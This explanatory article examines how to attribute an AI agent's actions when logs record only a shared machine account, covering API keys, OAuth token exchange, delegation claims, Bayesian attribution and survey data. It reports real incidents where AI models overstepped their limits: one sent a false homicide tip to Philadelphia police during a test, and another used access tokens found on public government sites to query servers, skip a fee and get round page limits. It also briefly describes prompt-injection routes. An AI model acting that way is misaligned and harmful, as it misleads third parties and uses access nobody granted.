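# Who answers for an AI agent's actions when the record shows only a shared machine account

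## Accounts, credentials and shared machine identities

Computer systems use accounts to track who does what. An account is an entry in a system's list of users, with a name, a set of permissions and a way to prove the right to use it. Some accounts belong to people, but organisations also create large numbers of service accounts for software, such as a backup program or a website that looks up stock levels in a database. When a program sends a request through its service account, the receiving system logs the account's name, just as it would log an employee's.

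An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. Agents need access like any other program, and companies often let them use an existing account. The account is then a shared machine identity, meaning a service account, key or login that more than one person, program or agent uses, so the record doesn't show which of them acted. This usually bothers no one until something goes wrong and somebody has to answer for it.

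Suppose a company's account "svc-payments" sends $48,000 to the wrong supplier at 02:14. A script pays bills through that account every night. An AI agent that handles invoices also uses the account, and it may have been acting on a request from Ana, an employee, or running on its own schedule. Ben, an engineer, knows the account's key and could have sent the payment by hand. The log has only one line about the payment, and that line is consistent with all four possibilities.

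### From the key to the log line

A person or program requested the payment through a call to the API (application programming interface) of the company's payment service, which is the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. The call specified an amount and a supplier, and it included a credential, which is whatever a caller presents to prove an identity or a permission. The credential was an API key, a long random string that the caller attaches to every request.

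The payment service has to establish which account the request belongs to (identification) and check the caller's proof of a right to use that account (authentication). A person logging in usually does these separately, with a username and then a password. An API key does both at once: the service looks the key up in a table, finds "svc-payments" next to it, and treats the match as proof. Next comes authorisation, the check on whether this account may do what the request asks. The account may make payments, so the service makes the payment and writes a line in its log, something like this:

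`02:14  svc-payments  create_payment  48,000.00 USD  supplier 3318  OK`

The service took the account name in that line from the table and never checked who or what was holding the key. Static API keys "do not prove identity", as NIST's *Back to the Future* puts it, because any person or program that has the key can make the call. The line is probably right about the time, the amount and the account. Real logs often have more columns, such as a network address, that may help an investigator, but the account name alone doesn't show whether Ben or the script made the call.

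The identity specialist Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes authentication from authorisation, which people often confuse. Knowing which software is making a request tells a service very little about whether to allow it, and a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person gave that authority. Authorisation also tends to be coarse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), in its review of existing controls, describes how a rule that lets an agent reach the payments API doesn't specify which payments it may make. So $48,000 can go to the wrong supplier without failing any check, because the rule only covers whether svc-payments may make payments.

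### How agents get access

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote the post quoted above in August 2026 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidelines many companies follow. They drew on public comments on an earlier NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). That paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The post contains no measurements and relies on decades of experience with human users and ordinary software. Fisher and Galluzzo's main complaint is that companies rushing to deploy agents are bringing back habits that security staff spent those decades trying to eliminate.

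The invented case uses a generic service account, so the log shows "svc-payments" whoever is behind the call. NIST's post doesn't mention service accounts by name, but its objection to sharing credentials "between humans or agents" clearly covers an account used by a script, an agent and an engineer. Identity management makes accountability possible by checking who is attempting a transaction and what they are allowed to do, and sharing credentials defeats the first check. NIST calls sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and considers it most damaging where a business needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. Its examples are financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

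A long-lived API key often comes with a service account, but many services also let an individual employee generate a key, in which case the log shows the key's label or the employee's name. If Ben had generated such a key and pasted it into the agent's settings, the 02:14 line would point to him even if he was asleep. NIST concedes that giving an agent a key is often the fastest way to get it running. It objects that the key works for anyone who obtains it, that it usually gives access to everything the API offers, and that people leave keys in plain text in configuration files and logs.

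NIST wants systems to use tokens instead. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed and time-limited, that states what the holder may do. A good token expires quickly, works with only one service and covers a narrow task. It can also be tied to a secret that the caller must prove it holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens. Better tokens limit damage more than they improve the record, though. If the script, the agent and Ben can all obtain a token as svc-payments, the log still shows only that account.

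If Ana gives the agent her username and password, it logs in to the payment service as her, and the log records its 02:14 action under "ana". This is called impersonation, because the agent appears to the receiving system as the person. NIST says sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common, for both personal and work accounts. *Five Primitives* ranks impersonation below the service account. That seems right, because "ana" identifies a person who may not have acted, and every later log that builds on the entry repeats the name, whereas "svc-payments" leaves open who acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reports that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own.

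When an agent uses a local user account, Ana or Ben starts it on a laptop in a session that is already open, so the agent doesn't log in. It inherits that person's files, saved keys and permissions, and the laptop's records show that person's username for every command it runs. Developers like to work this way, as do people who want help with spreadsheets and slides. NIST objects that the agent impersonates the user, has access to everything the user can reach, and may do things the user neither understood nor agreed to. It also objects that these agents aren't listed in any central register. NIST expects the practice to continue, so it recommends confining local agents, for example in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code without touching the rest of the machine.

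NIST and most others in the field instead favour giving each agent its own identity. The agent gets its own identifier, credentials and permissions, which the organisation ties to the person or system operating it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, also recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that systems reject any agent missing from a trusted register.

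The hard part is making sure that only the right program can get the credential. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, describes how one widely used tool, SPIRE, handles this. SPIRE runs a small program on each machine. When a process requests a credential, SPIRE checks properties of that process, such as the system user it runs under and a fingerprint of the software package it came from, against what administrators registered for that identity. It issues a signed identity document only if they match, so a different program on the same machine can't get the invoice agent's credential just by requesting it. Cloud companies sell versions of the idea. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google Cloud gives each agent an identity bound to the environment it runs in, to stop the reuse of stolen credentials, and Alibaba Cloud has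 its own agent identity service.

With this in place, and with separate credentials for Ben and the script, the log would read "invoice-agent", which would rule out two of the four possibilities. It still wouldn't show whether the agent was working for Ana, because that takes a token that names them both. Something can also be wrong even when the log names the correct agent. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out the actions.

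Shared accounts for agents seem to be ordinary practice, but nobody knows very well how common each arrangement is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has published two surveys, both paid for by firms that sell identity products for agents. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% reported shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a running program. The figures overlap because one company can do all three. The survey also found that 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. For the second survey, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the sponsor Strata gives 44% for static API keys, 43% for usernames and passwords, and 35% for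 shared service accounts. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. The sponsors stood to gain from alarming numbers, and one of them, Aembit, helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Why agents strain an arrangement that scripts did not

Companies have run scripts on service accounts for decades, often several to an account, mostly without serious problems. If a nightly payment script was the only thing using an account, the account name in the record was enough to identify the script. If two scripts shared the account, an engineer could read the code and rerun each script on the same inputs to see which one had made a particular payment.

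That test is much weaker for an agent, because an agent chooses its own steps. *AI Identity* notes that the same prompt may lead to materially different actions each time it is run. If the invoice agent pays the right supplier when Ben tries it again at noon, it may still have paid the wrong one at 02:14. The instruction can also be vague. South contrasts a button click, which clearly records what the user wanted, with a scanned invoice uploaded with a spoken command. The agent has to work out from the invoice and the command what it has permission to do. So even if Ana's request turns up, people may disagree about whether she was requesting this payment.

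An agent may also launch sub-agents or pass work down long chains of delegation, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that its operators can't always see this happen. A sub-agent that inherits the key is another user of svc-payments, possibly one that existed for a few seconds and that nobody at the company knew about. The agencies give an example similar to the invented case. Several agents approve payments together and the result is wrong, but the component that caused the error is hard to find because each agent had a narrow part in the decision and the logs are fragmented. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish one running copy of an agent from another.

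One agent may also serve many people. South describes agents in group chats and shared code projects, where users have different levels of permission, and found in late 2025 that no popular protocol supported this. The same agent can switch between working for a user and working by itself, and two of the four possibilities at 02:14 differ only in this way. If the agent acted at Ana's request, Ana is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. If it acted on its own schedule, its principal is presumably just the company. The program, the account and the key are the same in both cases. Asking a person to approve each payment may not settle the matter, since NIST cautions that people who get too many such requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

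### Who acted, who must explain, who must pay

Flanagan thinks perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is to help determine liability when something goes wrong. Flanagan writes that knowing which parties took part, what authority they had and what they did would "presumably" help someone decide who should bear the consequences. Flanagan is right to hedge, because the missing $48,000 raises three separate questions.

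The payment raises three questions. The first is whether the script, the agent or Ben, the engineer, made it, and if it was the agent, on whose behalf. Answering this from the log is attribution, an inference from evidence that may be thin. The second is who must explain the payment to the company's managers, its auditors or a regulator, and accept the consequences. That duty is accountability, and it can fall on someone who wasn't using the system that night, such as whoever decided that a script, an agent and an engineer could share one key. The third is who must pay. This is liability, a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty.

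Even when the facts are clear, identifying what took an action can leave open who was responsible and who is liable. Suppose a script followed its code exactly but paid the wrong account because someone had entered the wrong bank details for the supplier a month earlier. The company knows the script made the payment, but it still has to settle who was responsible for checking those details and whether anyone outside the company owes the money back.

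## Attribution: from a log entry to an actor

The company can ask straight away who let a script, an agent and an engineer share one key. Finding out who made the $48,000 payment takes longer, because an investigator has to infer it in steps, starting from the credential in the log line. The investigator first infers which running program presented the credential, then uses that program's records to infer which instruction it was following, and then infers who gave the instruction. The last links in the chain are the deployer, which put the program to work and gave it access, and the developer, which built it.

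With separate credentials, this might be fairly easy. The log would read "invoice-agent", and the company would know which server the agent runs on. The agent's records for 02:14 might contain a message asking it to pay what the company owes supplier 3318, and the chat system would show that the message came from Ana's account. The company is the deployer, and its contracts would show who developed the agent.

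Even then, an agent is harder to identify than a script. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model plus two layers of ordinary software: a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools and memory. The harness sends the payment request, so the payment service never interacts directly with the model, which may be running on another company's computers. Different firms may have developed the model and the harness. Several copies of the same agent may also be running at once, so an investigator who has identified the software still has to find out which copy sent the request.

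The instruction can also come from an attacker who hides it in text the agent reads, such as an invoice, a trick known as prompt injection. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites the security firm Check Point, whose detections of longer malicious injections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point also describes planted configuration files that an agent loads and trusts session after session. The person behind the 02:14 payment could therefore be an outsider who planted a file weeks earlier. If so, a message from Ana that same night would be a false lead.

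A shared identity breaks the chain at the start, between the credential and the running program, because the script, the agent and Ben all use "svc-payments". An investigator who can't identify the program doesn't know whose records to open, and so can't trace the instruction or the person who gave it. The deployer is still easy to find, since the account belongs to the company no matter who used it. But the investigator can't tell whether there is an agent developer to ask, because Ben may have sent the payment by hand.

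### Evidence that can stand in for the account name

When the log identifies only a shared account, an investigator must use records that people usually keep for other reasons, such as fixing faults.

The payment service may have recorded the network address the call came from. If the script runs on a server and Ben works on a laptop, the address might rule one of them out. It won't help if the script and the agent run on the same server, or if Ben logged in to that server remotely. Many companies also send all their outgoing traffic through one gateway, so all their calls to an outside service appear to come from the same address.

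Timing can help identify who made a payment. A script that works through the supplier list in order, with a call every few seconds, leaves a regular pattern, so a payment to supplier 3318 that falls between the calls for 3317 and 3319 probably came from the script. An agent's calls tend to be less evenly spaced because the model needs time to produce each step. Ben was probably asleep at 02:14, but engineers do get called out at night, and they are most likely to send a payment by hand during a call-out.

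A trace is much better evidence. It is the step-by-step record a harness can keep of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. If the agent's trace contains a call for $48,000 to supplier 3318 at 02:14, the agent almost certainly made the payment. A trace with no such call clears the agent only if the trace is complete and unaltered. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity security firm Hydden, argues in Stojan's article that a record can withstand tampering only if new entries can be added but old ones can never be changed, and if the program or person it describes can't access it. Dargan has a product to sell, but the argument is sound. It also applies to Ben, because an engineer with access to the server could delete a trace as easily as an agent could.

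Prompt logs hold the text that the model received, including any request from Ana. They are the most useful of these records for tracing the program's action to the instruction and the person behind it. A prompt log can show that a request came from Ana's chat account, but not that Ana typed it. Prompts also contain confidential material, which gives companies a reason to delete them early.

If the payment came with some text attached, an investigator might try to trace the text to an AI model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarks and other tools for doing this, and warns that fairly simple editing can remove or forge the signals. A payment reference of ten words is probably too short for a statistical watermark. Even if the text were traced to a model, that would not show that the agent made the payment, because Ben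 could have asked a chatbot to write the text.

### Working out the odds

Suppose none of this identifies the actor, because everyone's traffic goes through one gateway and the company has already deleted that night's traces. The company still knows that in the hour around 02:14 on a normal night, svc-payments makes 1,000 calls. The script makes 600 of them, the agent makes 300 for Ana and 90 on its own schedule, and Ben makes 10.

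Without other evidence, the script is the most likely source, at 60%. But the disputed call includes a memo, an optional free-text note to the supplier. The script never writes memos, the agent writes one in half its calls, whether it is working for Ana or on schedule, and Ben writes one in a tenth of his. The company can therefore consider only the calls with memos and look at who makes them.

| Who makes the call | Calls in the hour | Share with a memo | Calls with a memo | Share of all memo calls |
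|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 600 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Agent, for Ana | 300 | 50% | 150 | 76.5% |
| Agent, on schedule | 90 | 50% | 45 | 23.0% |
| Ben | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 196 | 100% |

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Written out for Ana, it gives:

`P(agent for Ana, given a memo) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.10) = 0.150 / 0.196 ≈ 0.77`

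So there is about a 77% chance that the agent was acting for Ana, a 23% chance that it was running on schedule, and a less than 1% chance that Ben made the payment. One short note has raised the probability that the agent made the call, for either reason, from 39% to 99.5%, which largely restores the link between the credential and the program.

The memo does not help show whether the agent was acting for Ana or on schedule. Before anyone looked at the memo, the odds that it was acting for Ana rather than on schedule were 300 to 90, or 10 to 3. Afterwards they are 150 to 45, which is also 10 to 3, because the agent writes memos equally often in both situations. The probability that it was acting for Ana rose from 30% to 77% only because the memo ruled out the script, and it is higher than the probability for the schedule only because Ana uses the agent a lot. The same calculation would give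 77% for any disputed payment with a memo in that hour, whatever Ana did that night. Whether 77% is enough depends on the standard of proof.

To tell the two apart, the company needs evidence that is more common in one situation than in the other. If 90% of the scheduled calls came between 02:10 and 02:20, and only 10% of the calls for Ana did, the 45 and 150 in the table would become 40.5 and 15. The schedule would then be the more likely source, at about 73%.

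The inputs are also less certain than they look in the table. Every line in the log reads "svc-payments", so the company has to get the counts from the script's own job records and from the agent's traces on other nights. The zero for the script is also an estimate. Seeing no memos in 600 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, the script would send three memos an hour, and its share would be 1.5%.

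A bigger worry is that a payment to the wrong supplier isn't a normal call. If the agent goes wrong three times as often on scheduled runs as on Ana's, perhaps because nobody checks the scheduled ones, the odds become 150 to 135 and Ana's share falls to 52%. The counts also cover only users the company knows about. A thief with a copied key made no calls on the normal nights, so the method assigns the thief a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

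### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results of the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The survey asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, and respondents could pick more than one answer. Of the respondents, 43% reported shared service accounts, 36% said agents had dedicated identities, and 12% didn't know.

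The best-known figure from this survey, that 68% can't tell agents' actions from people's, is weaker than it sounds. Baron reports that 32% could distinguish them "very clearly". The other 68% presumably includes people who could do it fairly well, and may include some who work at the 18% of organisations that use no agents. Each retelling has made the finding sound a little more alarming. The Cloud Security Alliance left out the word "very" in the headline of its press release, and Stojan, summarising a later research note from the Alliance, writes that 68% cannot "reliably" tell the two apart in logs.

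In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator", but only 25% agreed strongly. The two results seem contradictory unless only the most confident answers count, in which case they fit together quite well, with between a quarter and a third of respondents feeling sure. The wording is also loose. A company that could find the job an agent was running, but didn't know that Ana had started it, could honestly agree. Respondents were also rating their own ability, and nobody tested them on a real log line. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six points.

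Many companies may not much mind losing the name of the person who started an agent. Baron found that 28% of respondents place responsibility for an agent's unintended actions mostly on security or IT teams, 25% on developers or engineers, and only 6% on the person who started the agent.

In the survey that the identity company Strata paid for, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access controls. This is weak evidence about attribution alone, because a company with perfect records and sloppy permissions would belong in that 84%. A third survey, also by the Cloud Security Alliance, is more useful here. It found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises, so an investigator's list of suspects will often be incomplete, which makes a calculation like the one above less reliable.

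The Alliance also published a paper in April 2026 with Token Security, another firm that sells identity security. According to Claw Times, 65% of organisations in that study had suffered at least one security incident caused by agents in the previous 12 months, and 35% reported financial losses as a result. The true share could be higher or lower than 65%, because respondents had to attribute an incident to an agent before they could report it, and many companies seem unsure they can do that.

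Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, asked about this more directly in a February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders. Stojan reports that only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. This is a vendor's figure, and it has the same weakness as the 68%, because it excludes leaders who were fairly confident. A low number is still believable, since proof is a high standard.

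Arkose also found, in its report for the third quarter of 2026, that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate gave the website no verified information about which agent was visiting or on whose behalf. Arkose classified the sessions using its own methods and presumably its own customers' traffic, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere. If it is roughly right, a website that deals with an agent usually has even less evidence of who is acting than the company with the svc-payments log.

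### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The Philadelphia police were in this position in the summer of 2026. They run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, submitted a false tip through the site's form during an automated test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). In the tip, the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

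The police could see the text, the time and the case it referred to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so there was no credential from which to trace the sender. A careful reader might have noticed that the site gave no description for anyone to match. That would have suggested that the tip was worthless, but not that an AI model had sent it, since people send worthless tips too. The submission was marked as spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

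Anthropic found the source from its own side, and told the police that it discovered the incident on September 28. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, quotes both the model's task and the text of the tip, so the company evidently had a record of the run. That record supplied most of the chain: the program was a test run of Claude Haiku 4.5, the instruction was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and Anthropic was both deployer and developer. The link to a person is weaker, because somebody at Anthropic presumably set up the test but nobody chose the police site. The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms.

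Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic notified the police, they searched the website's tip records and found the submission. Two organisations that kept their records separately now had matching entries for the same event, which is far stronger evidence than either record alone.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the dates in their statement, the delay was closer to twelve weeks, since Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to tell the police, on October 7. Anthropic explains the nine days by saying it shared the finding "as soon as our technical review was complete", which it dates to October 8.

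The 72 days are harder to explain, and Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of Anthropic's report gives no reason for them. Perhaps nobody at either end was looking for this kind of thing, though that is a guess from the outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search transcripts from evaluations of pre-release models for cases where a model broke out of a closed test environment. Monitors like these could easily have missed the tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since October 2025 and filling in a public web form isn't a break-out.

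Other incidents in Anthropic's report more closely resemble the svc-payments case. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, read the settings file of a local government's online property map, found working access tokens there, and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In a separate project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the usual fee. The servers presumably logged these requests under the map's and dashboard's tokens, in which case an official reading the logs would have seen only familiar names. Anthropic grouped these incidents with cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has notified each government agency involved.

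Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said the incidents underscored the need for independent third-party verification. The false tip supports that view, because the police had no realistic way to trace it themselves. They learned its source only because the company that held the other record reviewed it and decided to tell them.

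## Delegation and impersonation: credentials that name both person and agent

The Philadelphia police had no credential to trace. The company in the invented case has one, but four possible users share it. The company could have avoided most of its trouble by giving the invoice agent a token that names both the agent and the person it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how software can obtain such tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693 in January 2020, before most companies had AI agents.

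RFC 8693 extends OAuth, a protocol that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The IETF working group's charter page, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users let a printing website fetch their private pictures. The printing website gets a token from an authorisation server, which checks who is asking and decides what to allow.

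### The same payment under each arrangement

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for one party to use another's rights. Under impersonation, the agent receives Ana's rights within some limits, and inside those limits the payment service cannot tell it from Ana. The log line for the $48,000 payment would be:

`02:14  ana  create_payment  48,000.00 USD  supplier 3318  OK`

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the payment service knows that it is using some of Ana's rights on her behalf. The line could then be:

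`02:14  ana via invoice-agent  create_payment  48,000.00 USD  supplier 3318  OK`

Impersonation with a token is milder than the password sharing that NIST complains about, because the agent never receives Ana's password and the server can restrict the token to one service, a few minutes or a single use. The authorisation server may also have a record that it gave the token to an agent, which could be used to correct the payment log, but Jones and colleagues don't require any part of the system to have this information. Impersonation has the practical advantage of working with services that support only user accounts.

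RFC 8693 covers tokens and leaves logging to whoever builds the service. If the payment service logs only the person's name, the log line will still read "ana" under delegation, even though the token contains the agent's name. A company that switches to delegation also has to change its logging.

### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose Ana was working late and asked the agent at 02:13 to pay what the company owes supplier 3318. The exchange would go like this:

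1. Ana signs in to the company's authorisation server and approves a screen describing what the invoice agent may do for her. The server issues a subject token, which represents Ana.
2. The agent proves its own identity with its own credential, such as the signed document that SPIRE gives a registered program, and obtains an actor token, which represents the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the payment service, limited to creating payments.
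4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Ana. If everything is in order, it signs a new token that names them both.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its payment request. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, makes the payment and logs both names.

Ana gives her approval in the first step through ordinary OAuth. RFC 8693 starts from an existing subject token and doesn't specify how, or how recently, she consented.

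An agent that sends just Ana's token can get only a token that lets it impersonate her. If it also sends its own token, the company's server settings determine whether the new token names them both. The server may even accept requests from software that hasn't authenticated itself, and Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

If Ana withdraws her approval at 02:14, the new token will normally keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it. This is a small problem if the token lasts only five minutes.

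Decoded, the token from step 4 is a short list of named fields, known as claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "iat": 1793672010,
  "exp": 1793672310,
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the company's authorisation server, and the audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token. The two long numbers are the times of issue (02:13:30) and expiry (02:18:30), in seconds since the start of 1970. The scope allows the holder to create payments. Ana is the subject ("sub"), the person whose rights the token conveys, and the invoice agent is the actor ("act"), the party using those rights.

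Real tokens often have a code in place of "ana". Jones and colleagues suggest using a pseudonym when the receiving service doesn't need the person's name. An investigator would then need the company's help to match the code to Ana.

If the company cancels the shared key and gives the script and Ben their own credentials, the log would show a different name for each of the four possibilities at 02:14: "payment-script", "ana via invoice-agent", "invoice-agent" for a scheduled run, and "ben".

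### Adding a sub-agent

Now suppose the invoice agent reads the invoice and passes the payment itself to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs its own token, so the authorisation server carries out another exchange and puts one "act" claim inside another:

```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-subagent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. Ana's authority therefore went first to the invoice agent and then to the payment sub-agent.

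Under RFC 8693, the payment service must base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". It can therefore refuse a payment if it distrusts the sub-agent, but not if it distrusts only the invoice agent that passed on the job. An investigator can still use the nested names to find out whose traces to open. However, the names are only as reliable as the server that recorded them, because the invoice agent doesn't sign its own entry.

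The server also needs some basis for letting the agent act for Ana in the first place. One option is a claim called "may_act", which it can put in Ana's subject token:

```
"sub": "ana",
"may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
```

When the invoice agent asks for a token, the server compares the agent's identity with the name in "may_act" and can reject any other program that has obtained Ana's token. The "may_act" field gives permission in advance, whereas "act" records that a delegation took place. Ana's token names only the invoice agent, so the company needs a separate rule on whether that agent may pass her authority to a sub-agent. Ana may never have heard of the sub-agent and probably wouldn't expect to be asked.

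### What newer proposals add

South's white paper favours tokens of this type, which keep the agent's identity separate from the user's. But many people who work on OAuth think "sub" and "act" are too simple for agents. George Fletcher, an identity specialist, told the working group in June 2026 that it needed a more capable mechanism, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Fletcher had asked the AI model Claude to find recent IETF drafts on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months, more than Fletcher could read. At the same meeting, Bjorn Hjelm complained that there were many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Dick Hardt, who is promoting a separate protocol called AAuth, argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation. AAuth had three deployments at the time.

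Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. Most of the 32 will probably never become standards, though a draft's chances improve once a working group adopts it. Each of the drafts below addresses a gap in RFC 8693.

One such gap is that the consent screen usually names an application, and several agents may run inside the same application. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes that the application name the specific agent when it sends Ana to the consent screen, and that the agent then authenticate itself to collect the token. Ana would know which agent she was approving, and the token would record the delegation. The draft expired in February 2026.

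South and several co-authors had proposed a broader scheme in January 2025 in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It uses one token for the user's identity and another for the agent's, which can include details such as the agent's capabilities and limits. A delegation token refers to both and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The paper also describes turning plain-language instructions into access rules that a person can inspect. If Ana had written "pay our regular suppliers, up to $10,000 each", a rule based on that sentence would have blocked the $48,000 payment. The scheme is a research proposal that draws on existing OAuth standards and has no formal status at the IETF.

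Another gap is that the token in the worked example allows any payment to any supplier for five minutes. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a token for a single transaction, which lasts minutes at most and which each internal service passes on unchanged. Without its audience and times, one for the 02:14 payment might look like this:

```
{
  "txn": "c312-0214",
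  "sub": "ana",
  "req_wl": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "tctx": {
    "action": "pay",
    "supplier": "3318",
    "amount": "48000.00 USD"
  }
}
```

The "txn" claim is a unique number for the transaction. If every service logs it, an investigator can collect all the log lines for one payment without relying on timing. The "req_wl" claim identifies the program that requested the token, and "tctx" holds the details that must stay fixed, such as the supplier. If a compromised service later in the chain changed the supplier, the next service would find that the request no longer matched the signed token.

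If a gateway in front of the agent requests the transaction token, the "req_wl" field identifies the gateway rather than the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) therefore proposed separate fields for the agent performing the action and for the person or system that started it.

Other drafts cover access to another company's services. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method, and *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) applies it to companies that already use single sign-on, where one login opens many applications. The company's login provider signs a statement that a particular application is acting for Ana. The application sends this statement to the other company's authorisation server, which applies its own rules before issuing a token.

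Parecki and colleagues designed this to work "without a direct user-approval step". That spares Ana another consent screen and lets the login provider record a connection it previously couldn't see. But the resulting token is evidence of the employer's policy and may not reflect any choice by Ana. It also may not name the agent. McGuinness notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that the grant permits an actor token but leaves the rules for handling it to later extensions.

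McGuinness proposes such rules, along with a label for each party's type. In existing tokens, the "sub" field might refer to a person, a service account or an AI agent, and there is no standard way to tell which. McGuinness also criticises the common shortcut of identifying the agent by the application's registration number, because one registration may cover several agents. The draft doesn't set policy on which agents may act for whom.

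RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no detailed rules for keeping the chain of actors intact from one exchange to the next. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer six options that differ in how much of the chain later services can see and whether they can verify it. In a companion to McGuinness's IETF draft, also at the IETF, each actor that appears in the chain signs its own part. This would fix the weakness in the sub-agent example, where the invoice agent's entry depended entirely on the server.

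| Proposal | Main addition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | Tokens that name a subject and an actor | Published standard since January 2020 |
| Agents acting on behalf of users, by Dissanayaka and Senarath | Consent to a specific agent | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Fixed details of one transaction | Working-group draft, version 11 (July 2026); due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
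| Transaction tokens for agents, by Raut | Fields for the agent and whoever started it | Individual draft (May 2026); due to expire on 23 November unless renewed |
| Identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Access across companies | Version 17 (July 2026); in the queue for publication as a standard in August |
| Identity assertion grant, by Parecki and colleagues | Cross-company access through single sign-on | Working-group draft, version 04 (May 2026); due to expire on 22 November unless renewed |
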